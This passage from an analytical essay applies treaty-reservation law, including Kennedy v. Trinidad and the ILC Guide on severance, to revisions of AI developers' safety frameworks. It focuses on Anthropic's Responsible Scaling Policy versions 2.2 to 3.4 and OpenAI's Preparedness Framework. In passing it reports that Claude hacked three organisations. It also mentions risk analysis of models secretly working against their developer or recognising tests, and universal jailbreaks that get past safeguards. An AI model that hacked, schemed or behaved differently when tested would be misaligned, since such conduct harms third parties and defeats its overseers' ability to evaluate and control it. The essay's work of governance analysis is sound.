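Four members of the Committee dissented. They argued that a state free to stay out of the protocol should also be free to accept it for some complaints and not others. They added that severing the reservation would have been wrong even if it had been invalid. Trinidad had left and rejoined only to add the reservation, so it plainly did not want to be a party without it. If the reservation was invalid, Trinidad was outside the protocol and the Committee could not hear Kennedy's complaint.

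The dissenters had the stronger argument about Trinidad's intention. It is hard to imagine clearer evidence that a reservation was essential to a state's consent. Trinidad's second withdrawal from the protocol, in March 2000, also supports their reading. This time it did not rejoin, and its exit took effect that June.

Kennedy's own case continued because he had complained before the exit, and the Human Rights Committee's *Mr. Rawle Kennedy v. Trinidad and Tobago* (2002) found that his mandatory death sentence violated his right to life. But because Trinidad responded to the severance by leaving the protocol, nobody there could bring a new complaint under it after June 2000, even about matters unrelated to the death penalty. The severance may not have been the only cause of the exit, since Trinidad was already retreating from international supervision. It had also denounced the American Convention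 on Human Rights on 26 May 1998, according to the petitioners in the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report Nº 89/01 Case 12.342 Balkissoon Roodal Trinidad* (2001).

### The Guide's presumption

The human rights bodies later softened their position. In 2003, members of the Human Rights Committee told the International Law Commission that severance was only a presumption. By 2007, a working group of the human rights treaty bodies had agreed that a state remains a party without its reservation unless its contrary intention is "incontrovertibly established".

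Pellet built his proposal on this idea. He accepted that the opposite presumption might fit the principle of consent better, and that neither the Vienna Convention nor customary law established the one he proposed. His reasons were largely practical. A state that makes a reservation wants to join the treaty, and its reservation may describe the terms it would like rather than the least it would accept. A better reservation is also easier to negotiate with a state that is already a party. Years can pass before anyone rules on a reservation, during which the state and its partners have behaved as if it were bound.

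The final Guide adopts the presumption in three guidelines, printed in the Centre for International Law text:

- Guideline 4.5.1 makes an invalid reservation "null and void", with no legal effect.
- Under guideline 4.5.2, this does not depend on whether other states object or accept, although a state that considers a reservation invalid should object, with reasons, as soon as possible.
- Under guideline 4.5.3, the author of an invalid reservation is bound by the treaty without it, unless the author has expressed a contrary intention or someone can otherwise establish one.

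Pellet's draft listed factors for determining that intention: the wording of the reservation, the provision it concerns, the treaty's purpose, the state's statements when joining, other states' reactions and the state's later conduct. The final guideline omits this list and adds two paragraphs that favour the reserving state. One lets the state declare "at any time" that it does not intend to be bound without its reservation. Under the other, if a treaty monitoring body has called the reservation invalid, a state that does not intend to be bound without it should say so within twelve months.

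These additions largely answer the objection from consent, but they also weaken the presumption, because a state can wait for an adverse finding and then decide whether to stay in the treaty. The twelve-month period is only a recommendation, and the guideline sets no penalty for missing it. In Trinidad's case, the guideline would probably have led to the dissenters' result.

Under the guideline, the state still cannot keep both the treaty and the invalid reservation. It can either accept the whole treaty or leave it. A framework could give a developer the same choice.

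### Reviving the earlier text

Severing a revision to a framework means restoring words the developer has deleted, whereas a court can sever a treaty reservation by disregarding it, because the reservation never changed the treaty's text. The table applies each answer to the earlier example, in which a developer changed "will halt" to "will consider halting".

| Consequence | For a state that excluded Article 5 | For the developer |
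|---|---|---|
| The author is no longer bound by the document | It is not a party | It has no framework and no duty to halt |
| The disputed provision drops out | It is a party, but Article 5 does not apply | Neither wording applies, so it has no duty to halt |
| Severance | It is bound by everything, including Article 5 | "Will halt" applies again |

Only severance leaves a duty to halt, so a reviewer who could not revive the earlier text would have very little to offer.

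In one respect, it is easier to justify a reviewer holding a developer to a text it has abandoned than to justify holding a state to a term it rejected. When Trinidad rejoined the protocol, it did not agree to let condemned prisoners use it. The developer wrote "will halt" itself, published it and worked under it, so restoring those words does not impose a duty it has always refused.

However, the developer also gave itself the power to revise the framework. It agreed to halt only for as long as the commitment stayed in the framework, so an authorised change can end the commitment. To prevent this, the developer must have agreed beforehand that some revisions would not take effect. Without that agreement, a reviewer can say that a revision defeats the framework's purpose but cannot restore what the revision removed.

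The reasoning in *Loizidou* is much stronger when a developer has agreed to a written review clause. Turkey had to infer the risk from other states' practice and protests, but the developer knows from the clause exactly what may happen if a revision to its framework fails review.

The reviewer would then have to decide how much of the old text to restore. If a single update weakens the pause commitment but also adds an outside audit, voiding the whole update would lose the audit, so the reviewer should normally strike only the part that fails. The reviewer can do this by following the European Court's last step, which is to remove the invalid words and check whether the rest still makes sense. The reviewer should also restore any definition the old commitment needs, such as the threshold that triggers a halt, because "will halt" means little without it.

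Sometimes the developer offers the audit in return for the weaker commitment. It should say so when it submits the revision, so that the reviewer can accept or reject the two together. This rule follows Lauterpacht's distinction between essential and incidental conditions, but requires the developer to declare what is essential before it knows the reviewer's decision.

If the old commitment depends on a test that no longer measures anything useful, the reviewer should restore the commitment and invite the developer to propose a better test. Until the reviewer approves one, the developer should use the most similar test that still works.

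The hardest case is conduct between the revision and the finding that it is incompatible. Under guideline 4.5.1, an invalid reservation never had any effect. If this rule were applied literally to a framework, a developer would be in breach from the day it relied on the new wording, even if it acted in good faith. Under guideline 3.3.2, however, a state does not incur international responsibility just by formulating an impermissible reservation. A framework could similarly impose no penalty for proposing an incompatible revision, or for relying on it in good faith before the finding. After the finding, the developer would have to comply with the old text, which might mean stopping a training run or withdrawing a model. Reviewing revisions before they take effect would avoid most of this problem, because the old text would never have stopped applying.

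### What could give a finding legal force

A reviewer's finding, like a treaty monitoring body's assessment, would have no more force than the instrument behind it. There are four obvious candidates for that instrument, and a lawyer would have to check each against local law because the details vary between countries.

A contract needs only one willing counterparty. A government buying access to a model could require the developer to keep the pause commitment as it stood on the day of signing and to accept the reviewer's decision on any change. If the contract instead refers to the framework "as amended from time to time", the developer can change its own obligations by publishing a new version. The main limitation is that outsiders usually cannot enforce a contract, and the parties can agree to drop the clause. A customer would also struggle to prove its losses from a missed pause, so the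 contract should provide for a court order or a right to terminate.

A provision in the company's charter, its founding legal document, would bind the developer more generally. It could prevent a revision from taking effect until the reviewer approves it. In Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, changing a charter normally requires approval from both the board and the shareholders, so management could not remove the clause alone. But shareholders lose money when a developer pauses, so they might also vote to remove it. The charter would therefore need to give somebody else, such as an independent trust, a veto over changes to the clause. Members of the public would still usually have no right to sue.

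A statute can bind a developer without its consent. It could require the developer to comply with its framework as if it had never made any change the regulator finds incompatible, which would give severance a clear legal basis. California's Senate Bill 53 does not do this, because it enforces whatever text is in place.

The statute should regulate what the developer does rather than what it publishes. A law that made an American company repeat promises it no longer believes in could face a free speech challenge, while a law that limits training or deployment is less open to one. The statute would also need a larger penalty than California's, which a developer might treat as a cost of releasing a model on time. A regulator that could ask a court to order compliance would be much harder to ignore.

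Laws against misleading statements already apply to companies, but they do less than a rule voiding incompatible changes would. A developer that removes its promise to halt but still tells customers it will halt is probably deceiving them. If it announces the change, the new statement is accurate, and the old one was false only if the developer never meant it or already knew it would not keep it.

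One American case comes closer to restoring an earlier text. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission brought a complaint against Gateway Learning, which sold reading products. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information, then rented it out and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The Commission alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was an unfair practice. Gateway settled and agreed not to apply such changes to information it had already collected without customers' consent.

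The case settled before a court could test the theory. The customers had also given up something specific in reliance on the old policy, which most members of the public have not done. The theory might help a business that bought a model while the developer was promising stricter safeguards, but it is a weak basis for reviving a commitment to the public as a whole.

### What the framework would have to say

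None of these sources works well with a framework that only reserves a power to revise. The developer would need to add clauses like these:

- **"A revision that weakens a commitment takes effect only when the reviewer approves it."** This places the limit on the power to revise, where the consent problem arises.
- **"If the reviewer rejects any part of a revision, the text it would have replaced stays in force, with the definitions that text needs."** This provides for severance and prevents a gap in which neither version applies.
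- **"The developer intends to remain bound by the earlier text if a revision fails."** Guideline 4.5.3 makes the result depend on the author's intention, so the framework should record that intention before any dispute.
- **"The developer may not change these clauses, the framework's purpose, or the reviewer's appointment, funding or access to evidence without the reviewer's consent."** Otherwise the developer could first make the reviewer's decisions advisory, then weaken the pause commitment a week later.
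- **"A framework published within two years of a withdrawal counts as a revision of the earlier one."** Trinidad left and rejoined on one day to narrow its obligations. A developer could do the same by withdrawing its framework in the morning and publishing a weaker one in the afternoon.

The clause protecting the review system also lets a reviewer block its own replacement, so the developer needs some way to remove a reviewer that is incompetent or has stopped working. An arbitrator could decide a request to remove the reviewer, and the old reviewer or a temporary substitute could do the reviews until then.

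A developer could still delete all five clauses if nothing outside the framework protected them. Declaring a clause unamendable wouldn't prevent this, because the company could delete the declaration too. The contract, charter or statute therefore has to cover the review clauses as well as the commitments.

### If the developer withdraws the framework

Even if a clause is well protected, the developer can still abandon the whole framework, as Trinidad eventually did with its treaty. The developer would be most tempted to do this when a reviewer restores an expensive commitment shortly before it would have to act on it.

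A state that leaves a treaty loses the benefits of membership and may damage its relations with the other parties, whereas a developer has fewer reasons to stay in a voluntary framework. Withdrawal would attract bad publicity and might upset staff or customers, but a developer could decide to accept that in order to finish a model. A reviewer worried about withdrawal might approve a doubtful revision because a weakened framework seems better than none.

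A law can change this calculation by requiring a framework for something the developer needs, such as permission to deploy its largest models or eligibility for government contracts. California's requirement to publish a framework partly does this, but a developer could still replace an ambitious framework with a modest one. To prevent that, the statute would have to include the rule that treats a replacement as a revision.

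A developer could also promise twelve months' notice before withdrawing, the minimum under the default treaty rule, and its existing commitments would apply in the meantime. Kennedy's case suggests a further protection. Trinidad's exit did not end his case because he had complained before the exit took effect. A framework could similarly continue to govern any model whose training began before the withdrawal took effect. The developer could still withdraw, but withdrawing would not allow it to finish a training run that the framework required it to stop.

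Few companies would volunteer for all of this. Stricter exit terms make a developer more likely to refuse the review clause or to promise less at the start. A voluntary scheme might do better with a short notice period and the rule on existing models, which would leave the developer free to make different promises about future models.

### Weaker remedies

Where no law or contract supports a binding decision, a reviewer can still respond to a revision without voiding it. One model is the reservations dialogue described in the annex to the Guide (Centre for International Law text). In that dialogue, the state should explain why it needs the reservation and review it periodically, and its critics should give reasons for their concerns.

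Suspension is the strongest remedy short of voiding the change. The reviewer delays the revision for a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, while the developer reconsiders it. The developer keeps the final decision, so it may accept a suspension more readily than a veto. A delay is particularly useful when the revision would permit something irreversible, such as releasing a model's weights. But a suspension also needs a source of legal force, and a determined developer can wait for it to end.

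A reviewer could instead publish a finding that the revision is incompatible and leave the new text in place. The reviewer would need only access to the evidence and permission to publish. The effect depends on whether anyone acts on the finding. For example, a government could write its contracts so that it can terminate them after an adverse finding, or an insurer could raise the developer's premium. Without such consequences, the developer may treat the finding like any other critical report.

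A duty to re-justify would require the board to vote again after reading the finding and to publish its response. California's rule sets no standard for a justification. To improve on it, the duty should require the developer to state what the new text permits that the old text prohibited, why a smaller change could not achieve the same aim, and what evidence would lead it to restore the commitment. A board could still answer these questions badly, but it could no longer describe removing a pause commitment as a routine update.

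Under a voluntary scheme, the best combination is probably a short suspension, then a public finding, then a second board vote. The reviewer should publish the finding before the vote so that the directors know what outsiders will read if they approve the change.

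## The test applied to actual revisions

The table assumes that Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework each had a reviewer from the start, and that Anthropic's reviewer approved every version up to 2.1. It shows how the reviewers would probably have ruled on four later revisions. The Anthropic rows use the purpose drawn earlier from the company's 2025 text.

| Revision | Baseline | Purpose | Element affected | Result |
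|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | First version (December 2023) | Release or develop dangerous models only with adequate safeguards | Strength of the safeguards when a rival is less careful | Compatible, but each use of the clause needs review |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 2.1 | Prevent catastrophic harm by making training and deployment conditional on adequate safeguards, except where competitors act recklessly | Protection of model weights from employees | Compatible |
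| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 2.2 | Same as for version 2.2 | The condition on training and deployment | Incompatible in part |
| Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) | Version 2.2, plus the parts of version 3.0 that passed | Same as for version 2.2 | The Trust's oversight of Risk Reports | Compatible, because it only adds duties |

Version 3.0 is the difficult one. A reviewer who stated the policy's purpose more broadly would approve it.

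### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Anthropic's policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under version 2.2, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards once it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The ASL-3 standard covered both misuse by users and theft of the model's weights. Version 2.2 changed a footnote about which thieves the company had to guard against.

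The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as anyone who has persistent access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model, though it still covered other employees, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies.

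Anthropic argued that the weapons risk arises when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely through a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft, and added that few employees could steal the weights. But if one of them published the weights, a single theft would give everyone an unguarded model, which Anthropic's explanation doesn't address.

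The revision still passes. It weakens an essential element, but only against one kind of thief, and Anthropic still could not train or deploy a dangerous model without the rest of the safeguards. The reviewer should have asked how many employees the exclusion covered, particularly because Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month. A developer that narrows a standard just before having to meet it should show that the remaining risk is small, not just that the old standard was hard to meet.

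Critics at the time were more concerned about another promise. In 2023 Anthropic had said that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later said that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise had also covered tests to detect when a model was approaching those thresholds.

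Anthropic had recorded the end of that promise in the change log for version 2.1, six weeks before version 2.2. The reviewer was probably right to approve version 2.1, because although Anthropic could now define safeguards late, it still committed to describing those for each threshold before training or deploying any model that reached it. That commitment became more important once the earlier promise was gone.

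### OpenAI's exception for rivals

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards when a rival is less careful, but only under the conditions described earlier. The clause passes the test because of those conditions. An exception that applied whenever "competition requires" would fail, since it would let OpenAI relax any safeguard at any time.

The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival still allows a large reduction in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's block 50%, OpenAI could drop to 60% and still meet the condition. A third company with a similar clause could then cite OpenAI's reduction to justify its own. The condition that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase should prevent this, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition. A reviewer could therefore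 approve the clause and still treat each decision to use it as a separate revision.

A reviewer would have to compare the full text of the rewrite OpenAI announced in August 2026 with version 2, and should look first at the safeguards version 2 requires while a "Critical" model is still in development. That commitment was starting to restrict OpenAI when the rewrite began, so weakening it would need a much better justification than the 2025 clause did.

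### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0, Anthropic divided its response to each danger threshold into two parts: what it plans to do regardless of other companies, and what it recommends for the whole industry. The table compares Anthropic's own commitments before and after the change.

| Capability | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards required | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
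| Helping expert teams develop more dangerous weapons | ASL-4 safeguards expected, with details to follow | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on the threat |
| Dramatically speeding up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, to stop theft by states | Ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, alignment assessments and externally reviewed Risk Reports |

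The last row describes nearly the same capability in both versions, the ability to produce two years of AI progress (at the 2018–2024 rate) in one year. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to have stronger security for such a model. Version 3.0 recommends that every developer reach roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute, but does not commit Anthropic to reaching that level if other developers do not.

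The company also stopped defining safeguard tiers in advance. It still uses ASLs to describe the protections on existing models, but it now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer must be able to argue about a model's safety. This change would be acceptable by itself, because a developer can make training conditional on a convincing argument just as well as on a list of controls. Version 3.0 recommends such arguments for the industry, but in most circumstances it does not make Anthropic's own training depend on them.

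A duty to delay survives in two situations, both involving models that cross the research threshold:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

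Neither duty applies in a close race with one careless competitor. A clear lead may also be rare. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Version 3.0 also drops some smaller commitments from version 2.2. It no longer requires exercises to prepare for incidents, including a pause in training, or notice to the US government when a model needs more than the basic safeguards. Its thresholds no longer mention radiological or nuclear weapons, and it omits the promise to study cyberattacks. That promise had never triggered any particular safeguard, so a reviewer in February 2026 might have accepted its removal. In July, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had hacked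 three organisations, which would have given a reviewer good reason to reconsider the deletion.

### What the additions are worth

Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, are the most substantial addition. In the August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argues claim by claim that its models are unlikely to be secretly working against it. The report also covers unreleased models and lists ways the analysis could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

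Anthropic also grades itself on the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. In February 2026 it undertook to develop, by January 2027, a way of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Another goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects on security, and Anthropic reported in April that it had done so. But starting a research project does not in itself make a company better protected against theft, and under the old rule the company needed that protection before it trained the model.

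*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), praises the Roadmap and Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI hopes that other developers will copy them, but worries that some will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything comparable.

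These additions do not replace the condition on training and deployment. A reader of a Risk Report may learn that a model is dangerous, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still approve its release. Anthropic promises to explain why it went ahead, and in some cases it also needs approval from the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under version 2.2 the company had promised not to make such a reckless decision, whereas the new requirements make it harder to hide and somewhat harder to make.

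### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic openly described what had gone wrong. The company had hoped that reaching a danger threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not show that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

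Governments had also moved slowly, and Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the higher standards alone. It cited a RAND report that calls the fifth security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers, "currently not possible". The company said that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

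Anthropic deserves some credit for dropping its pause commitment openly. Keeping the commitment but quietly redefining "adequate safeguards" would have done as much damage, and a reviewer might have missed it. But under the object and purpose test, a reservation that excludes a treaty's central duty is incompatible even if the state makes it openly.

The reasons also support a smaller change than the one Anthropic made. Version 2.2 already required the company to act as though a model had crossed the threshold when tests were ambiguous. Anthropic says it did this and introduced the relevant safeguards. The uncertainty made it harder to persuade other people, but it did not stop the company from protecting its own models.

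The evidence on security has a similar gap. RAND described the fifth level as out of reach, but version 3.0 recommends roughly the fourth level for the most dangerous models. Version 2.2 warned that those models might need more than ASL-4 security, so Anthropic could reasonably worry about how strict the requirements would become, but it did not show that the minimum was impossible to meet.

### The case for incompatibility

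Version 2.2 presented the whole policy as a commitment, and the rest of the document put that commitment into effect. Anthropic tested a model, decided whether it had crossed a threshold, checked the required safeguards, and then either went ahead or held back. Exercises on pausing training prepared staff to hold back. Under version 3.0, the company still tests its models and studies the risks, but in most cases it does not promise to stop if the results are bad.

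On this view, the revision meets all three conditions for incompatibility. The promise was essential, the tests and thresholds depended on it, and without it the policy became mainly a system for planning and reporting. AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin made the same complaint, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (October 2026). He listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about the risk.

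Calvin also criticised the separate framework that Anthropic wrote to comply with its legal duties, saying it contains no binding provisions on internal deployments. If he is right, Anthropic did not move the lost commitment on internal models into that framework.

The timing also deserves scrutiny. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models able to replace an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed this threshold but that it was getting harder to be confident of that. Version 3.0 replaced the scheme two weeks later. Anthropic said openly that it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, and there is no need to suspect a hidden motive. But it still changed its obligations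 when they were about to become burdensome.

### The case for compatibility

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defended the revision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the same day. He expected people to be upset by the move away from hard commitments, but answered that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

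The 2025 text gives him considerable support. The escape clause about competitors is a footnote to the paragraph on how Anthropic changes its policy, so it was a warning about future revisions. Both the footnote and version 3.0 rest on the idea that Anthropic's own models would add little risk if another developer went ahead recklessly. Version 3.0 also keeps the footnote's two duties. Where Anthropic relies on such a comparison with other developers, it must acknowledge the overall risk and describe its efforts to get governments to act.

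But the footnote applied only if a specific event had happened, and Anthropic did not claim in February 2026 that it had. It described a related danger, in which one developer stops while careless ones carry on, and wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". Version 3.0 therefore turned an exception for a particular event into the normal rule before the event took place. Karnofsky also conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself in advance. That impression counts against his argument, because a reviewer has to take the purpose from the published text.

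A more ambitious defence is that the old commitment might have defeated the policy's purpose. If Anthropic paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, which could leave the world less safe. If that is true, a reviewer who restored the pause commitment would preserve the policy's wording but put the people it was meant to protect at greater risk.

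This depends on a forecast about competitors, and on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz doubts that it does much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even its best practices badly inadequate, though he credits the company with some sacrifices for safety. Someone who shares his view would expect a unilateral pause to do much less harm than Anthropic fears.

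GovAI defends the revision more modestly, arguing that on balance a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. That is sensible advice, and it may be a good reason to let Anthropic withdraw openly from a promise, but it doesn't show that the policy survived the withdrawal intact. GovAI leaves open whether the revision will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

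### How the purpose decides the result

The two sides largely agree about what changed. They disagree about what the policy was for, and the result follows almost automatically from each answer:

- **To manage catastrophic risks from AI.** Version 3.0 passes easily. Anthropic still studies the risks, keeps its existing protections and publishes more than before.
- **To make the world as safe as possible from AI.** Version 3.0 passes if a unilateral pause would have made matters worse, and fails if it would not. The reviewer has to decide a contested question about competition between companies, which a lawyer or a testing expert is poorly placed to do.
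- **To keep Anthropic from training or deploying dangerous models without adequate safeguards.** Version 3.0 fails for the higher thresholds, because the company may now go ahead in circumstances where it had promised to stop.

The last answer fits the earlier text best, and some of the evidence comes from version 3.0. Anthropic writes there that its previous policy committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That slightly overstates the old commitment by leaving out the footnote on competitors, but it still rules out the idea that the earlier policy was about the world's total risk all along.

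The result is uncertain, because a reviewer who gave more weight to the list of purposes in version 2.2 could conclude that version 3.0 still serves them. I expect competent reviewers to disagree about this revision fairly often, even after reading the same documents.

### What the reviewer would strike

A finding of partial incompatibility would leave most of version 3.0 in force, including the Risk Reports, the Roadmap and the external reviews. The new approach to the lowest threshold, under which Anthropic promises to maintain protections at least as strong as before, would also stay. The reviewer would restore the general commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the old exception for competitors.

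Anthropic could object that there was little to restore. The detailed pause procedure in version 2.2 was written for models that needed ASL-3 safeguards, which the company had already put in place, and it had never defined ASL-4. The objection is fair for the procedure, but the commitment to specify safeguards before training a model that reached a threshold was not limited to ASL-3. If the reviewer restored that commitment too, Anthropic would have to define ASL-4 security before it trained a model that needed it.

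Anthropic could then submit a narrower revision. For example, it might propose to continue past a threshold only if a competitor already had a comparable model with weaker safeguards and the Board and the Trust both agreed that a pause would increase overall risk. Version 3.0 already requires their joint approval when a similar comparison plays a major role in a decision. This revision would have a good chance of passing, because stopping would remain the rule and Anthropic would have to justify each exception with evidence.

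### More power for the Trust

Version 3.2 needs no compatibility review because it only strengthened the Trust's role in the review of Risk Reports. It doesn't repair version 3.0, though. The new powers let the Trust find out more about a dangerous model, but not stop Anthropic from training one. Under Anthropic's current wording, a review that the Trust requests may also be private. A reviewer who accepts version 3.2 should make clear that the decision covers only the new powers, or Anthropic could later claim that the whole text had passed.

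Later versions reduce a few commitments. Under version 3.0, Anthropic shared complete Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff, who could object if the public version left out too much. Version 3.4 requires it to share the complete reports with at least 200 employees, while the rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cites the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information. This change should pass the test, since 200 people are still enough for someone to notice a misleading omission. Anthropic revises the policy often, so version 3.4, from July 2026, may no longer be the newest.

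### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its general pause commitment, Anthropic announced a pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic had stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public and delayed the early training of its next model from November to January. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop later ones.

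According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models, and needed time to meet them. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up restricted computing clusters to protect model weights. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

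This is very close in substance to what version 2.2 promised. Anthropic set a standard, found that it had not yet met that standard, and held back training until it did. It accepted what Amodei called "costly delays" less than two weeks after its shares began trading. This is evidence against critics' prediction that the company would never stop once it had removed the promise.

The promise made a difference, but Anthropic chose the standard, the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it, and it can change any of them. UNN reports that Amodei had recommended that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using new models to develop their successors, but Anthropic settled on 14. If it had chosen two days, or none, nobody could have said it was breaking its policy.

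The policy may have played some part in the delay. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report from earlier in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy. This second-hand account does not establish that the policy required the delay. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has expressly said that it may pause in cases its commitments do not cover, so a voluntary pause is also consistent with the text.

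The difference between the two versions would matter most if Anthropic's models crossed the research threshold. According to UNN, METR published a study in November that found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. That does not show that they had crossed the threshold, because Anthropic had clarified in July that a large speed-up from AI tools is not enough if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing. Suppose they crossed it in January. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security capable of stopping theft by states, and an outsider could have asked whether it did. Under version 3.4, the outsider could ask for a Risk Report and an external review, but could hold the company to a delay only if one of the two competitor scenarios applied.

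Amodei (2026) draws a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Anthropic was willing to do so in November. Amodei also calls for laws that would make companies assess security and alignment before training new frontier models and let regulators block the training if the risks were unacceptable.

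A reviewer should therefore give the November pause limited weight. The pause is good evidence that Anthropic still believes some safeguards should come before training, which supports the narrower reading of the policy's purpose. But it can't make the February text compatible, because the reviewer is judging what Anthropic may now do, and the company may end the pause at any time. Anthropic could add the 14-day wait to its policy without review, but a later cut to seven days would need to be reviewed.
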